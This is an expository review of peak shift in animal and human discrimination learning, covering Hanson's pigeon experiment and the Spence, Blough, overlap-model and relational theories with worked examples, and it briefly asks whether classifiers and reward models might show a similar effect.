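# Peak shift in discrimination learning as an explanation of supernormal responses, in animals and in trained AI models

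## What peak shift and supernormal stimuli are

Peak shift can occur when an animal learns to tell similar things apart. For example, an animal gets food for responding to a light of one colour and nothing for responding to a light of nearly the same colour. When an experimenter later shows it a range of colours, the animal often responds most to a colour it never saw in training, a little beyond the rewarded colour on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists have studied this effect in the laboratory since the 1950s. By then, ethologists, who study the natural behaviour of animals, had collected cases that look similar, in which an animal prefers an exaggerated artificial object to the real one. Researchers disagree about whether the two effects are the same.

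### Hanson's experiment

Later papers repeatedly cite an experiment with pigeons that Hanson published in 1959. The birds pecked for food at a small disc, or key, which Hanson could light with a single wavelength. All of them learned that pecking earned food when the key was lit at 550 nanometres (nm), a yellowish green. Four groups also saw a second light, at 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm depending on the group, and pecking at it earned none. A control group trained with the 550 nm light alone.

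Hanson then showed the birds 13 wavelengths and counted the pecks at each. Pecks no longer earned food, a procedure called testing in extinction, because rewarding pecks at a new colour would have taught the birds about that colour and distorted the measurement. The university textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization* explains that the method works because animals that have been getting food only occasionally keep responding without it long enough to sample many stimuli. Even so, an unrewarded test may teach them a little, since they can learn that the new stimuli bring no food.

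The control birds pecked most at 550 nm and progressively less at wavelengths further from it. Gray (1970), in *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training*, found that 21 of the 24 birds also trained with an unrewarded light pecked most at a wavelength shorter than 550 nm, on the side away from the unrewarded light. The average curve of each of the four groups peaked at 540 nm. Birds whose unrewarded light was 560 nm pecked a lot at 540 nm but much less at 530 nm and below, according to Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*.

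S+ is the training stimulus for which responding earns a reward, which in this experiment is the 550 nm light, and S− is the one for which it does not. Discrimination training teaches a learner to respond differently to S+ and S−. A generalization gradient is the curve of response strength across a range of test stimuli, including ones the learner never encountered in training. Peak shift occurs when the gradient's highest point is displaced from S+ in the direction away from S−.

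Later accounts often add that the shift gets larger as S− moves closer to S+. Gallaghar, Provost and Bizo, in *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, and Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, report Hanson's result this way, as did Hanson himself. Gray objected that the peak was at 540 nm in every group, whether S− was 5 or 40 nm from S+. The disagreement is probably about measurement. If the test lights nearest to S+ were at 530 and 540 nm, the peak could fall at only a few wavelengths, and a small difference between groups would show only in how the pecks were spread around it.

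The heights of the peaks did not match Hanson's expectations either. Hanson had worked from a 1937 theory by the psychologist Kenneth Spence, in which a learned attraction to S+ and a learned avoidance of S− are added together. Dunsmoor and LaBar (2013) credit that theory with predicting the shift itself two decades in advance. The theory also implied that the peak would be lower the closer S− was to S+, but Gray reports that the data did not show this.

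The height of a gradient's peak can change without its location changing. Discrimination training often makes an animal respond more to S+ than it did before S− was introduced, an effect known as behavioural contrast, and this can happen with no peak shift at all. A gradient also doesn't show that an animal fails to tell the stimuli apart. Dunsmoor and LaBar point out that pigeons trained on one colour still peck at colours across a boundary they can easily see, such as that between blue and green. A bird that reliably pecks more at 540 nm than at 550 nm can evidently tell the two lights apart.

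Hanson's pigeons showed a bounded shift, or peak shift, in which responding peaks and then falls at more extreme values, in their case at 530 nm. Other experiments produce an open-ended shift, in which responding keeps rising towards the extreme, with no peak inside the tested range. Which one appears depends a good deal on the kind of stimulus. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the evidence from psychology and ethology and sorted stimuli into two types. Along an intensity dimension, such as loudness or brightness, each step up activates the sense organ more, and the gradient often rises all the way. Along a rearrangement dimension, such as the wavelength of light, total activation stays about constant and only its pattern changes. The gradient then peaks close to the familiar stimuli, and the response at the peak is not much stronger than the response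 to the familiar stimuli.

A bird with a peak shift along a colour range prefers a colour slightly more extreme than the one it learned, rather than the most extreme one available.

### Supernormal stimuli

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one. In an early example from 1937, Koehler and Zagarus offered ringed plovers white dummy eggs with black speckles. The plovers preferred these to normal eggs, which are light brown with dark brown speckles.

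The plovers' preference resembles Hanson's result in that the animals in both cases favoured something they had never encountered, which differed from the familiar object in a particular direction. But Hanson controlled which key colours were rewarded, whereas nobody controlled the plovers' experience of eggs or withheld a reward when they sat on the wrong thing, so any S− in their case is conjecture. Ghirlanda and Enquist observe that Koehler and Zagarus tried no other dummies, so there is no gradient to examine. The experiment cannot show whether the birds' preference would have grown with even starker eggs or fallen away, as the pigeons' pecking did at 530 nm. Deciding whether such egg preferences are peak shifts requires the field evidence as a whole.

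### How general the effect is

Peak shift has been reported in rats trained with tones as well as in pigeons trained with coloured lights. Gray cites a 1960 experiment in which Pierrel and Sherman obtained it in rats with tones as S+ and S−. For some years, though, it was reasonable to suspect that the effect was limited to pigeons and coloured lights, because nearly all the early demonstrations used wavelength and Jenkins and Harrison had failed to get it with tones. In 1965 Guttman suggested that it might be specific to wavelength.

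Gallaghar and colleagues cite demonstrations of peak shift in chickens, goldfish, guinea pigs, horses, monkeys, pigeons, rats and humans. The stimuli include coloured lights, line angles, locations in space, human faces and caricatures of faces. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007), in *Generalization of color by chickens*, studied the effect in chicks that had learned to take one colour and leave another. The form of the task does not seem to matter much. Most animal experiments let the subject respond or hold back, but Livesey and McLaren cite work by Blough in 1973 in which pigeons had to choose between two responses, and the gradients shifted there too.

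The evidence for peak shift is less clear in insects. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) reports experiments in which bumblebees learned to visit one stimulus (S+) and avoid another, and were then tested with a series of six. The bees visited the stimulus just beyond S+ about as often as S+ itself. The paper describes this as a relatively weak peak shift, which is fair because responses plateaued across S+ and its neighbour instead of peaking beyond S+. Earlier studies had also reported peak shift in bees.

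Ghirlanda and Enquist make the much broader claim in their review that patterns of generalization are largely the same in insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, across the senses, and in behaviour as different as feeding, drinking and finding a direction. They add that it makes little difference whether the animal learned its response or inherited it. Because their claim covers gradients of every kind, it is weaker support for peak shift in any one group than a direct test would be. But it makes it unlikely that peak shift depends on some special feature of the pigeon.

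*Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (Lee and Livesey, 2018) describes peak shift as easy to find in animals under suitable conditions but elusive in humans, whose responses on simple tasks more often keep rising towards the extreme. Humans do show peak shift, with responses that peak and then fall, when the difference between the training stimuli is hard to put into words.

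### When the shift fails to appear

Training on S+ alone leaves the peak at S+. Guttman and Kalish showed this in 1956 by training pigeons to peck at a 550 nm light and testing them at 11 wavelengths from 490 to 610 nm. The response curve was roughly bell-shaped and centred on 550 nm. Hanson, who built on this experiment, got the same result in his control group. The rule holds for rearrangement dimensions, but on an intensity dimension, as Ghirlanda and Enquist stress, a stronger stimulus can draw more responses than S+ even without an S−. A preference for the louder or brighter stimulus is therefore not by itself a sign of discrimination training.

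The peak also stays at S+ when S− does not lie on the same dimension. When Jenkins and Harrison rewarded pigeons for pecking during a 1000 Hz tone but not during silence, the birds later responded most at about 1000 Hz. Silence differs equally from every tone, so it gives a bird no reason to prefer higher tones to lower ones. White noise, which contains all frequencies at once, has the same effect when used as S−. The peak also does not shift when S− stimuli flank S+ at equal distances on both sides. *When time matters*, a 2026 paper on conditioning, cites a human experiment with that design that found no shift, and explains that standard theories predict this result because the effects of the S− stimuli on either side cancel out.

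Peak shift can also depend on how the stimuli are presented. Honig found in 1962 that pigeons that saw S+ and S− side by side, rather than one after the other, showed no peak shift.

The effect of very long training on peak shift is more contested. In 1966 Terrace trained pigeons on the same discrimination for 60 sessions and tested them along the way. By Gray's account, all four birds showed a peak shift after 30 sessions, two after 45 and one after 60. Yarczower and Curto report in *Stimulus Control in Pigeons After Extended Discriminative Training* that in one of Terrace's two experiments the gradient was still lopsided after 60 sessions, even though its peak had returned to S+, so S− apparently still had some influence.

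Terrace's explanation was that S− provokes an emotional reaction while the animal is still making mistakes, and that the reaction wears off. Hearst (1971), in *Contrast and Stimulus Generalization Following Prolonged Discrimination Training*, tested this with tilted lines and 64 sessions. The gradients around both S+ and S− were as steep as they usually are after much briefer training, and the birds' raised rate of response to S+ had not faded, contrary to Terrace's account. In 1973, Dukhayyil and colleagues varied the length of the extra training. According to a summary by the Behaviorist Book Club, a website on behavioural research, some birds given a great deal of extra training showed a peak shift and others did not, with no clear pattern. Long training can remove the shift, but not reliably, and the best-known evidence that it does comes from a handful of birds.

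Terrace had found another way to prevent the shift two years earlier. In ordinary discrimination training, an animal responds to S− at first and stops only gradually. Terrace instead waited until the bird had settled into pecking at S+, then introduced S− for two seconds at a time and slowly lengthened the exposures. Birds trained this way learned the discrimination while hardly ever pecking at S−, and their gradients showed no peak shift.

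The shift may depend on the animal having learned to hold back from S−. Work by Yarczower and colleagues partly supports this. In 1966 they arranged the rewards so that pigeons pecked at about the same rate to both stimuli even though the conditions of reward differed, and the shift disappeared. In 1968 they made the frequency of reward equal while the pecking rates differed, and the shift returned. But the birds trained without errors may have learned more about S− than Terrace's tests could reveal, because they pecked so little near S− that any dip in the gradient there would have been invisible. Later experimenters kept some food coming during the test, which raised the overall rate of pecking, and most of the errorless birds then pecked least at S−. This result concerns the low point of the gradient, so Terrace's finding about the peak still stands, but it is harder to interpret.

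Finally, the shift sometimes fails to appear, and the reason is unsettled. Gray repeated Hanson's experiment with tilted lines instead of colours. Fifteen pigeons learned to peck at a vertical line and to ignore one tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees, depending on the group. They showed behavioural contrast, but none showed a peak shift. Three earlier studies that Gray describes had also failed to find one with tilted lines. Gray had wondered whether they failed because they skipped a preliminary phase of training on S+ alone, but including that phase in the new experiment made no difference.

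Bloomfield (1967) and Thomas and Lyons (1968) did get a shift with tilted lines. The four unsuccessful studies may have failed because they all placed S− too far from S+, at least 30 degrees away. Gray worried more broadly that journals seldom publish negative results, so nobody knows how often the effect has failed to appear. This is less of a concern now that researchers have found the shift in many species and with many kinds of stimulus, but it still applies to anyone who assumes a peak shift where no one has measured a gradient.

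### Two questions

Some machine learning models also learn from examples of what to favour and what to reject. A classifier scores how strongly an input belongs to a category, such as how much a picture looks like a dog. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Either could in principle give its highest score to something more extreme than any example it trained on.

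Two questions remain. The first is whether peak shift explains supernormal responses, such as the plovers' preference for black and white eggs. The second is whether trained AI models also show peak shift and, if they do, whether their preference peaks slightly beyond the training examples and then falls, as it did in Hanson's pigeons, or keeps rising.

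## The view that learned attraction and learned avoidance add up

Whether peak shift can explain supernormal responses depends partly on what causes it. The oldest explanation is Spence's 1937 theory, which Clark Hull developed in 1943. In this theory, rewarding an animal for responding to S+ during discrimination training builds up a tendency to respond, called excitation, which is strongest at S+ and spreads to similar stimuli. Responding to S− without reward builds up a tendency to hold back, called inhibition, which is strongest at S− and spreads in the same way. The animal's response to any stimulus is the excitation for that stimulus minus the inhibition.

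Excitation alone always peaks at S+, so the shift must come from subtracting inhibition. When S− is close to S+, inhibition cancels much of the excitation at S+. Just past S+, on the side away from S−, excitation has barely fallen but inhibition has fallen a good deal, so the net response is stronger than at S+.

Researchers still use the theory. *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, a 2016 review of tests of animals' emotional states, draws learned attraction and learned avoidance as bell curves and treats the response to an in-between stimulus as resulting from their interaction.

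### A worked example

Take Hanson's S+ of 550 nm and an S− of 560 nm. Assume that both tendencies follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 nm, and that inhibition at its highest is 0.6 times excitation at its highest. The response to a wavelength x is then:

exp(−(x − 550)² / 450) − 0.6 × exp(−(x − 560)² / 450)

The 450 is twice the square of 15. At S+, excitation is 1.00 and inhibition is 0.48, which leaves a response of 0.52. At 544 nm, excitation is only 0.92, but inhibition is 0.34, so the response reaches its peak of 0.58. By 530 nm the response has fallen to 0.33, so the theory predicts a bounded shift, as it should for coloured lights.

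The same formula gives a prediction for each of Hanson's four groups. The last column shows where each group's average curve actually peaked, according to Gray.

| S− | Predicted peak | Predicted response at the peak | Predicted response at S+ | Observed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 nm | 545 nm | 0.47 | 0.43 | 540 nm |
| 560 nm | 544 nm | 0.58 | 0.52 | 540 nm |
| 570 nm | 546 nm | 0.80 | 0.75 | 540 nm |
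| 590 nm | 549 nm | 0.98 | 0.98 | 540 nm |

The predicted shift is in the right direction in every row. Its size is also about right for the two nearest S− lights, because a bird that followed these curves would peck slightly more at 540 nm than at 550 nm if offered those lights. But with S− at 590 nm, the predicted peak moves by less than 1 nm. No experiment of this kind would detect so small a shift, yet Hanson's birds still favoured 540 nm.

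That result was probably not due to chance. Stevenson (1966) trained 24 pigeons with S− at 574 nm and tested some of them only with lights around S+. Those birds responded most at 538 and 544 nm, whereas the formula gives a peak at about 547 nm.

Wider curves bring the predicted peaks closer to the observed ones, but they make the curve for the 560 nm group too flat. With a standard deviation of 30 nm, the predicted peaks for the four groups fall at 543, 540, 538 and 542 nm, which is close to what Gray reports. But the birds in the 560 nm group should then have pecked nearly as much at 530 nm as at 540 nm, and they pecked much less at 530 nm. The two tendencies could also have different widths. *When time matters* cites evidence that inhibition usually spreads more widely than excitation. If inhibition has a standard deviation of 25 nm and excitation stays at 15 nm, the peak for the 560 nm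 group moves only about 2 nm, which makes the fit worse.

Spence's theory therefore predicts the direction of the shift fairly firmly but its size only loosely. Ghirlanda and Enquist object that the theory has to assume both the shape of the curves and the rule for combining them.

Subtraction also implies a mirror image of peak shift. In the worked example the response is lowest at about 577 nm, well beyond S−, so an animal should respond least to something more extreme than the stimulus it learned to avoid. This is hard to observe, since a pigeon that hardly pecks at S− cannot peck much less at anything else. In 1965 Guttman addressed this problem by first rewarding six pigeons for pecking at 19 colours between 510 and 600 nm, which raised their pecking across the whole range, and then training them to discriminate between 550 and 560 nm. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that the birds' average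 curve had its low point beyond S−, although very low responding still obscured part of the pattern.

### An S− on each side

Spence's theory also predicts that the peak will stay at S+ when two S− stimuli lie at equal distances on either side of it, because the slopes of their inhibition curves cancel out at S+.

*When time matters* used this arrangement in two online experiments with about 250 people each. Participants saw coloured rectangles and pressed a button when they expected a bolt of lightning. An aqua rectangle (S+) came before lightning on nine of its 12 appearances, while a slightly greener one and a slightly bluer one never did. Participants then judged 15 colours from green to blue, by rating the chance of lightning in one experiment and by pressing the button in the other. In both experiments, average responses were highest at S+ and fell on either side, in line with an earlier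 experiment of the same design by Ng and colleagues.

These results agree with Spence, but they support his theory less than they appear to. The researchers were studying the effect of a delay between the colour and the lightning. When they fitted curves to individual responses, they fixed the peak at S+ in advance, so they did not estimate whether individuals' peaks had moved slightly. They also had no comparison group with a single S−, which would have shown whether there was a shift for the second S− to cancel. As they point out, other theories of human peak shift predict the same outcome.

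### Why simple subtraction fails

Spence's theory fails most obviously at predicting how much the animals respond, because subtracting inhibition can only lower a response. In the worked example, the peak response should be 0.58 for birds trained with S− at 560 nm and 1.00 for control birds that never met an S−. Hanson found that birds trained with an S− actually pecked more at their peak than control birds did at theirs, which is a form of behavioural contrast.

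Grossberg (2020), in *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities*, keeps the two bell curves but places them in a network of competing nerve cells. Each cell excites its near neighbours and inhibits more distant ones. Subtracting the inhibition curve from the excitation curve leaves a narrower hump of activity, and because the competition keeps total activity roughly constant, that hump is also taller.

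A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose the positive part of the net curve in the worked example is scaled up until its total matches that of the excitation curve alone. Its peak then rises from 0.58 to about 1.26, above the control birds' 1.00. With S− at 590 nm, the scaled peak is about 1.14 high and shifts by less than 1 nm. This second result resembles that of Gray's pigeons trained with tilted lines, which showed behavioural contrast but no peak shift.

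Grossberg's explanation extends beyond reward. *How children learn to understand language meanings*, a later paper on the same kind of network, applies it to how people perceive the direction of motion. This breadth is attractive, but it means the explanation is supported more by a general theory of the brain than by tests with pigeons.

Addition has a similar problem when there are two S+ stimuli, whose excitation should add up. In 1957 Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for pecking at two colours. If the colours are 10 nm apart and each has a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 nm, the response midway between them should be 1.89 times the peak for either colour alone. The birds did respond most in the middle, but only slightly more. When the colours were 30 nm apart, the same curves predict a single broad hump, but the birds' responses had two peaks. Narrower curves would produce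 two peaks, but Kalish and Guttman concluded from this experiment and a later one with three S+ stimuli that simple addition does not correctly predict responding.

Bell-shaped curves cannot produce an open-ended shift, which is this view's most important failure in explaining supernormal stimuli. Far enough from both training stimuli, excitation and inhibition both fall to nearly zero, so the difference between them does too. The net curve therefore always peaks and then falls. Yet responses to sounds often keep rising with loudness across the whole tested range.

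For example, in *Auditory intensity generalization after CER differentiation training*, Zielinski and Jakubowska (1977) trained 32 rats to tell white noise at 50 decibels (dB) from white noise at 70 dB. One noise was a danger signal that made the rats interrupt their search for food, and the other was safe. The rats' reactions changed steadily in one direction across the range of test noises. Noises beyond the danger signal disrupted their behaviour more than the danger signal did, and noises beyond the safe one encouraged food-seeking more than the safe one did.

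The same problem affects any theory in which an animal responds to a new stimulus according to its similarity to S+, because nothing can be more similar to S+ than S+ itself. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, argues that the difference between intensity and other characteristics begins in the sense organs, and that a theory of generalization should start there. In a similar case involving size, reported in *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats trained to approach a panel of one length approached a panel twice as long more strongly than the training panel.

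### Stimuli as patterns of activation

In 1975 Blough proposed that a stimulus activates many elements in the animal, rather than a single point on a scale, and that similar stimuli activate many of the same elements. Each element has a strength, and the response depends on the combined strength of the active elements. After each trial, the strengths change in proportion to the animal's error, which is the difference between what it expected and what it got.

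Peak shift results from the overlap between the elements that the training stimuli activate. Elements that respond to both S+ and S− gain strength on some trials and lose it on others. Elements on the far side of S+ from S− are active on rewarded trials but hardly at all on unrewarded ones, so they grow strong and make up for the weakness of the shared elements. A stimulus just beyond S+ activates more of these strong elements than S+ does, so it produces a stronger response.

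Blough's approach also partly explains the height of the peak. If the overlap between two lights' elements follows the 15 nm bell curve, and training continues until the response is 1 at 550 nm and 0 at 560 nm, the response peaks at about 542 nm with a value of 1.33. That is a third higher than the response to S+ would have been without an S−. But the response at S+ is still 1, so the approach doesn't explain why animals respond more to S+ in behavioural contrast.

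Ghirlanda and Enquist criticize Blough's model for leaving its elements unspecified, which Blough also regretted, and for assuming a spread of activation that cannot account for the effects of intensity. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, they propose using the activity of receptor cells in the eye or ear, which an experimenter can measure.

In their model, a stimulus is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor. The overlap of two stimuli is what mathematicians call their scalar product: multiply the two activities of each receptor and add up the results. For patterns a and b:

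a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Overlap differs from similarity in that a stimulus can overlap more with another stimulus than with itself. The pattern (0.6, 0.4) has an overlap of 0.52 with itself. The same pattern at one and a half times the strength, (0.9, 0.6), has an overlap of 0.78 with the original. The model thus explains why an animal trained only with S+ may respond more to a louder or brighter version of it.

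After discrimination training, the model ranks stimuli by their overlap with S+ minus their overlap with S−. With small letters for the patterns of activation:

d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

The higher d is, the stronger the response. The formula still subtracts avoidance from attraction, as Spence did, but does not assume bell curves. It can also be written as s·(s+ − s−), which shows that d is a weighted sum of receptor activities, the same form of calculation used by the simplest trained classifiers. Activity in a receptor raises d if S+ activates that receptor more than S− does, and lowers it if S− activates the receptor more.

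Now draw a straight line from s− through s+ and onwards. Any point on it can be written as s(x) = s− + x(s+ − s−), where x is 0 at s−, 1 at s+ and more than 1 beyond s+. Putting this into the formula for d gives:

d(s(x)) = s−·(s+ − s−) + x‖s+ − s−‖²

The first term does not depend on x. The second multiplies x by the squared distance between the two training patterns, which is positive whenever they differ. So d rises by the same amount with every step along the line. The only limit is that a receptor's activity cannot go below 0 or above 1.

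Two receptors are enough to show this. Let s+ be (0.6, 0.4) and s− be (0.4, 0.6). Subtracting s− from s+ gives (0.2, −0.2), so d is 0.2 times the first receptor's activity minus 0.2 times the second's. d is −0.04 at s−, 0.04 at s+ and 0.12 at (0.8, 0.2). At (1, 0), where the line reaches the limit of the receptors' range, d is 0.20, five times its value at s+.

The two activities add up to 1 at every point on that line, so an open-ended shift can occur without a stimulus that is stronger overall, as long as each receptor's activity can keep changing in the same direction. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest testing this with a pair of white lights. In S+, the left light would be dim and the right one bright, and in S− the reverse. Their model predicts that animals will respond more and more as the contrast between the lights increases beyond that of S+, even though the total light stays constant.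 A bounded shift in that experiment would be strong evidence against the model.

### Why colour turns back and loudness does not

The straight line runs through the space of receptor activities, and most ranges of real stimuli do not follow a straight line in that space. As a light's wavelength gradually shortens, a receptor tuned to a short wavelength becomes more active until the light reaches its preferred wavelength, then less active. The pattern of activation therefore follows a curved path. It may start out in the direction that raises d, but it soon turns away and d falls, so a change of wavelength produces a bounded shift.

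If the model has many evenly spaced receptors with bell-shaped sensitivities, the overlap between two wavelengths falls off as a bell curve with the distance between them. Along such a range, d is the difference between two bell curves of equal height. The model therefore reproduces Spence's theory for rearrangement dimensions, with the curves derived from the sense organ. If those curves again have a standard deviation of 15 nm, the peaks for Hanson's four groups fall at 537, 540, 544 and 549 nm.

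The model therefore implies that the shift grows as S− moves closer to S+, which fits Ghirlanda and Enquist's reading of Hanson's data better than it fits Gray's. It gives almost no shift when S− is at 590 nm, like the worked version of Spence's theory. The model also assumes a long row of evenly spaced colour receptors, which a pigeon's eye does not have, though Ghirlanda and Enquist say their results depend little on the number of receptors or the exact shape of their sensitivities.

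Loudness works differently because a louder noise always activates the ear more. If the rest of the animal's surroundings stay the same, raising the volume moves the pattern of activation along a roughly straight line, so d keeps rising or keeps falling, depending on training. The animal should prefer noises louder than S+ if S+ was the louder training noise, and noises quieter than S+ if it was the quieter one.

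Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975), in *Some Effects of Response-Independent Reinforcement on Auditory Generalization Gradients*, trained rats with noises of 78 and 87 dB. The louder noise was rewarded for one group and the quieter noise for the other. As Ghirlanda and Enquist present the data, both groups responded more to the rewarded noise than to the unrewarded one, and more still to noises further in the same direction. This is good evidence that the rats were not simply drawn to loud noises, because then both groups would have responded more to louder ones.

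In one of Huff and colleagues' conditions, food arrived at unpredictable times during the second noise whether or not the rats responded. The rats responded less during that noise and a peak shift still appeared, but there was also a smaller peak between the two training noises, which the overlap model doesn't explain. The shift is also hard to explain with Spence's theory, because the theory ties inhibition to the absence of reward and these rats were still getting food. It fits better with Yarczower's finding that the shift depends on how much an animal responds to each stimulus.

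Taken literally, the overlap model also predicts that rats rewarded during the quieter noise will respond most in silence. Ghirlanda and Enquist allow for such exceptions, since real animals bring other experiences to a test. For example, a rat that has spent long silences without food has a reason not to respond during silence.

The contrast between colour and loudness matters for supernormal stimuli. If the model is right, the same training can produce either a mild preference for something slightly beyond S+ or a preference that keeps growing as the stimulus becomes more extreme, depending on how the sense organ reacts to the feature.

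### What the overlap model cannot explain

The model has trouble with tilted lines. Lines with different tilts that cross at the same point activate the same receptors only near that point. A line 20 degrees from S+ therefore overlaps with it about as little as a line 60 degrees away, so the model predicts nearly equal responses to both. But generalization gradients for tilted lines look much like those for colours, with responses falling gradually as the tilt changes.

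Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest calculating overlap at a later stage of vision, after cells have combined the signals from groups of neighbouring receptors. Two lines with similar tilts would activate many of the same groups. This is biologically reasonable, but it gives up some of the model's appeal, because once theorists can choose the stage at which to measure overlap, the model may need hypothetical elements, as Blough's did. Ghirlanda and Enquist acknowledge this risk and give it as one reason they calculated overlap at the sense organs.

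A weighted sum of receptor activities also cannot account for some discriminations. An animal may learn to respond to a light alone or a tone alone, and to withhold the response when both or neither are present. If the light and the tone each raise d, the two together must raise it further. Here too, Ghirlanda and Enquist would add an earlier stage of processing, which could treat the combination as a separate stimulus.

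The model also does not explain how much an animal responds. Strictly, d only ranks stimuli, so the model does not predict whether Hanson's birds should have pecked more or less than the control birds. Ghirlanda and Enquist get the right shapes for Kalish and Guttman's experiment by adding the overlaps with both S+ colours, but they compare responses only within one gradient and do not predict how these compare with the responses of birds trained on a single colour.

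A deeper problem is that the model leaves out learning. It assumes that two animals that respond the same way to S+ and S− will also respond the same way to new stimuli, however they were trained. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a counterexample, known as blocking. An animal that learns to respond to a light, and is then trained with the light and a tone together, learns little about the tone. An animal trained with both from the start learns more about the tone, even though the two animals respond equally strongly to the pair.

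Terrace's experiments on errorless training are a counterexample closer to peak shift. His pigeons learned to peck at S+ and not at S−, as ordinarily trained birds do, but their responses peaked at S+ rather than shifting away from S−.

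## The view that learners follow a relation or a rule

Spence, Blough, and Ghirlanda and Enquist all assume that an animal learns how strongly to respond to particular stimuli. On a rival view, the animal learns how S+ differs from S−. It learns to respond to the greener light or the larger panel, whatever the exact colour or size. An animal that has learned "larger" should respond most to the largest object available, which would be a simple explanation of why an exaggerated object can draw a stronger response than the real one.

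### Transposition

The oldest evidence for this view is transposition, in which an animal applies a learned preference to a new pair of stimuli. In 1918 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described hens that had learned to take food from the darker of two grey papers. Köhler then offered them that paper next to a still darker one. The hens usually chose the new paper, although they had found food only on the old one.

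Spence showed in 1937 that transposition could arise without any learning about relations, as Johnson and McLaren (2022) point out in *Modelling Dual-Processes in a Connectionist Network*. If an animal responds more to a stimulus just beyond S+ than to S+ itself, it will choose that stimulus when it sees both. So the hens may not have learned "darker", even though they seem to have done so.

The two explanations make different predictions for more extreme pairs. The table takes the earlier worked example, with S+ at 550 nm and S− at 560 nm, and compares what Spence's theory predicts with what a bird would do if it had learned to choose the shorter wavelength.

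| Pair offered | Response strengths in Spence's theory | Choice in Spence's theory | Choice of a relational learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 or 540 nm | 0.52 and 0.55 | 540 nm | 540 nm |
| 540 or 530 nm | 0.55 and 0.33 | 540 nm | 530 nm |
| 530 or 520 nm | 0.33 and 0.12 | 530 nm | 520 nm |

When stimuli are presented one at a time, a learner that follows a simple relation should show an open-ended shift, while one that goes by similarity should show a bounded shift. This test only works on a rearrangement dimension such as colour, because on an intensity dimension, such as the brightness of Köhler's greys, Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model also predicts responses that keep rising.

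Spence's explanation of transposition also has a weakness. It depends on a peak shift, but Honig's pigeons saw S+ and S− side by side, as Köhler's hens did, and showed none. Animals may be more likely to learn a relation when they can compare the two stimuli directly.

### Judging against a running average

A relational learner can prefer a stimulus that is not the most extreme. In 1991 David Thomas and colleagues tested an explanation of peak shift based on adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge each stimulus against a running average of the stimuli they have met, called the adaptation level. They might remember S+ as "slightly longer than average". When the test introduces new stimuli, the average moves, and a different stimulus may then count as slightly longer than average. The range of test stimuli should therefore determine where the peak falls.

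*A step to the left and a jump to the right* tested this with a blue square that appeared for one of 11 durations, numbered from shortest to longest. In one condition, S+ was duration 10 and S− was duration 8. Each appeared 16 times in training, so the average was 9 and S+ was one step above it. The test presented all 11 durations six times each, with an average of 6. Over all 98 trials, the average is:

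(32 × 9 + 66 × 6) / 98 = 6.98

In the first condition, S+ was duration 10 and S− was duration 8. Adaptation-level theory predicts that by the end of the test people will respond most at 7.98, one step above their adaptation level, which is close to the duration they had learned to reject. Spence's theory predicts a peak above 10. In a second condition, S+ was 8 and S− was 10. Here adaptation-level theory predicts a peak at 5.98, and Spence's theory predicts one somewhere below 8.

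All 24 participants completed both conditions, pressing a button when they recognised S+. The average position of the durations they accepted was 9.09 when S+ was 10, and 6.75 when S+ was 8. The researchers concluded that adaptation-level theory predicted the direction of both shifts but overestimated their size.

Their evidence against Spence is weaker than it seems, because they measured the average position of the responses rather than the peak. When S+ is 10, the test includes nine shorter durations and only one longer, so ordinary mistakes pull the average down. A bell curve centred on 10, with a standard deviation of two steps, would give an average of 9.2. Even the same curve centred on 11 would give an average below 10. The shift in the other condition is clearer, but both theories predict it.

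Thomas's 1991 experiment is harder for Spence's theory to explain. One group learned to respond to the second of 11 light intensities and not to the fourth. Under Spence's theory, their peak should have moved below 2, but it moved up, towards S−. Adaptation-level theory had predicted a peak at 4.2. But Livesey and McLaren (2017), in *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension*, note that intensity produces lopsided gradients in animals too, and that the eye adapts to brightness during a long test. Either effect could have moved the peak without any judgement about relations.

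The theory also doesn't specify how heavily to weight training trials relative to test trials, so its predictions can be adjusted. And it cannot explain every human case, since Spetch and colleagues reported in 2004 that faces produced a peak shift without an effect of test range.

People may rely on the running average only when they have no better way to remember S+. In a second experiment, *A step to the left and a jump to the right* compared two groups who learned to recognise a line tilted at 55 degrees, the eighth of 11 tilts. Those who treated it only as a line accepted tilts with an average position of 6.62. Another 24 new participants, who were asked to imagine the line as a clock hand and read the time, had an average of 7.87, so the shift almost disappeared. Someone who remembers "about one o'clock" has a fixed value to compare new lines with.

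### When people discover the rule

On simple tasks, people usually produce open-ended gradients, which suggests that they follow a rule such as "the bluer one goes on the left". In their 2009 experiments, Livesey and McLaren tried to make such a rule hard to find. They trained 32 people to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish green, so each colour served as the S− for the other. They showed unrelated patterns between the colours to prevent direct comparison. Accuracy reached only about 67 per cent.

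The test used 15 colours from greenish yellow to greenish blue, and gave no feedback. In the first third of the test, accuracy was highest three steps beyond the training colours and fell towards the extremes. By the last third, accuracy in the same people no longer fell towards the extremes, so the shift had changed from bounded to open-ended.

A second experiment linked this change to awareness of the rule. Of the 74 people who learned the task well enough to include, 42 could later describe the difference between the two training colours. Throughout the test, their accuracy kept rising towards the extreme colours. The other 32 showed a peak at first, which then disappeared. Livesey and McLaren argue that these people first responded by similarity, then noticed from the wide range of test colours that the squares varied in hue, and adopted a rule.

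Similarity alone does not easily explain the change, because nothing during the test rewarded people for their responses to extreme colours. But the evidence about awareness is only correlational, and people answered the questionnaire after the test, when the rule had become obvious.

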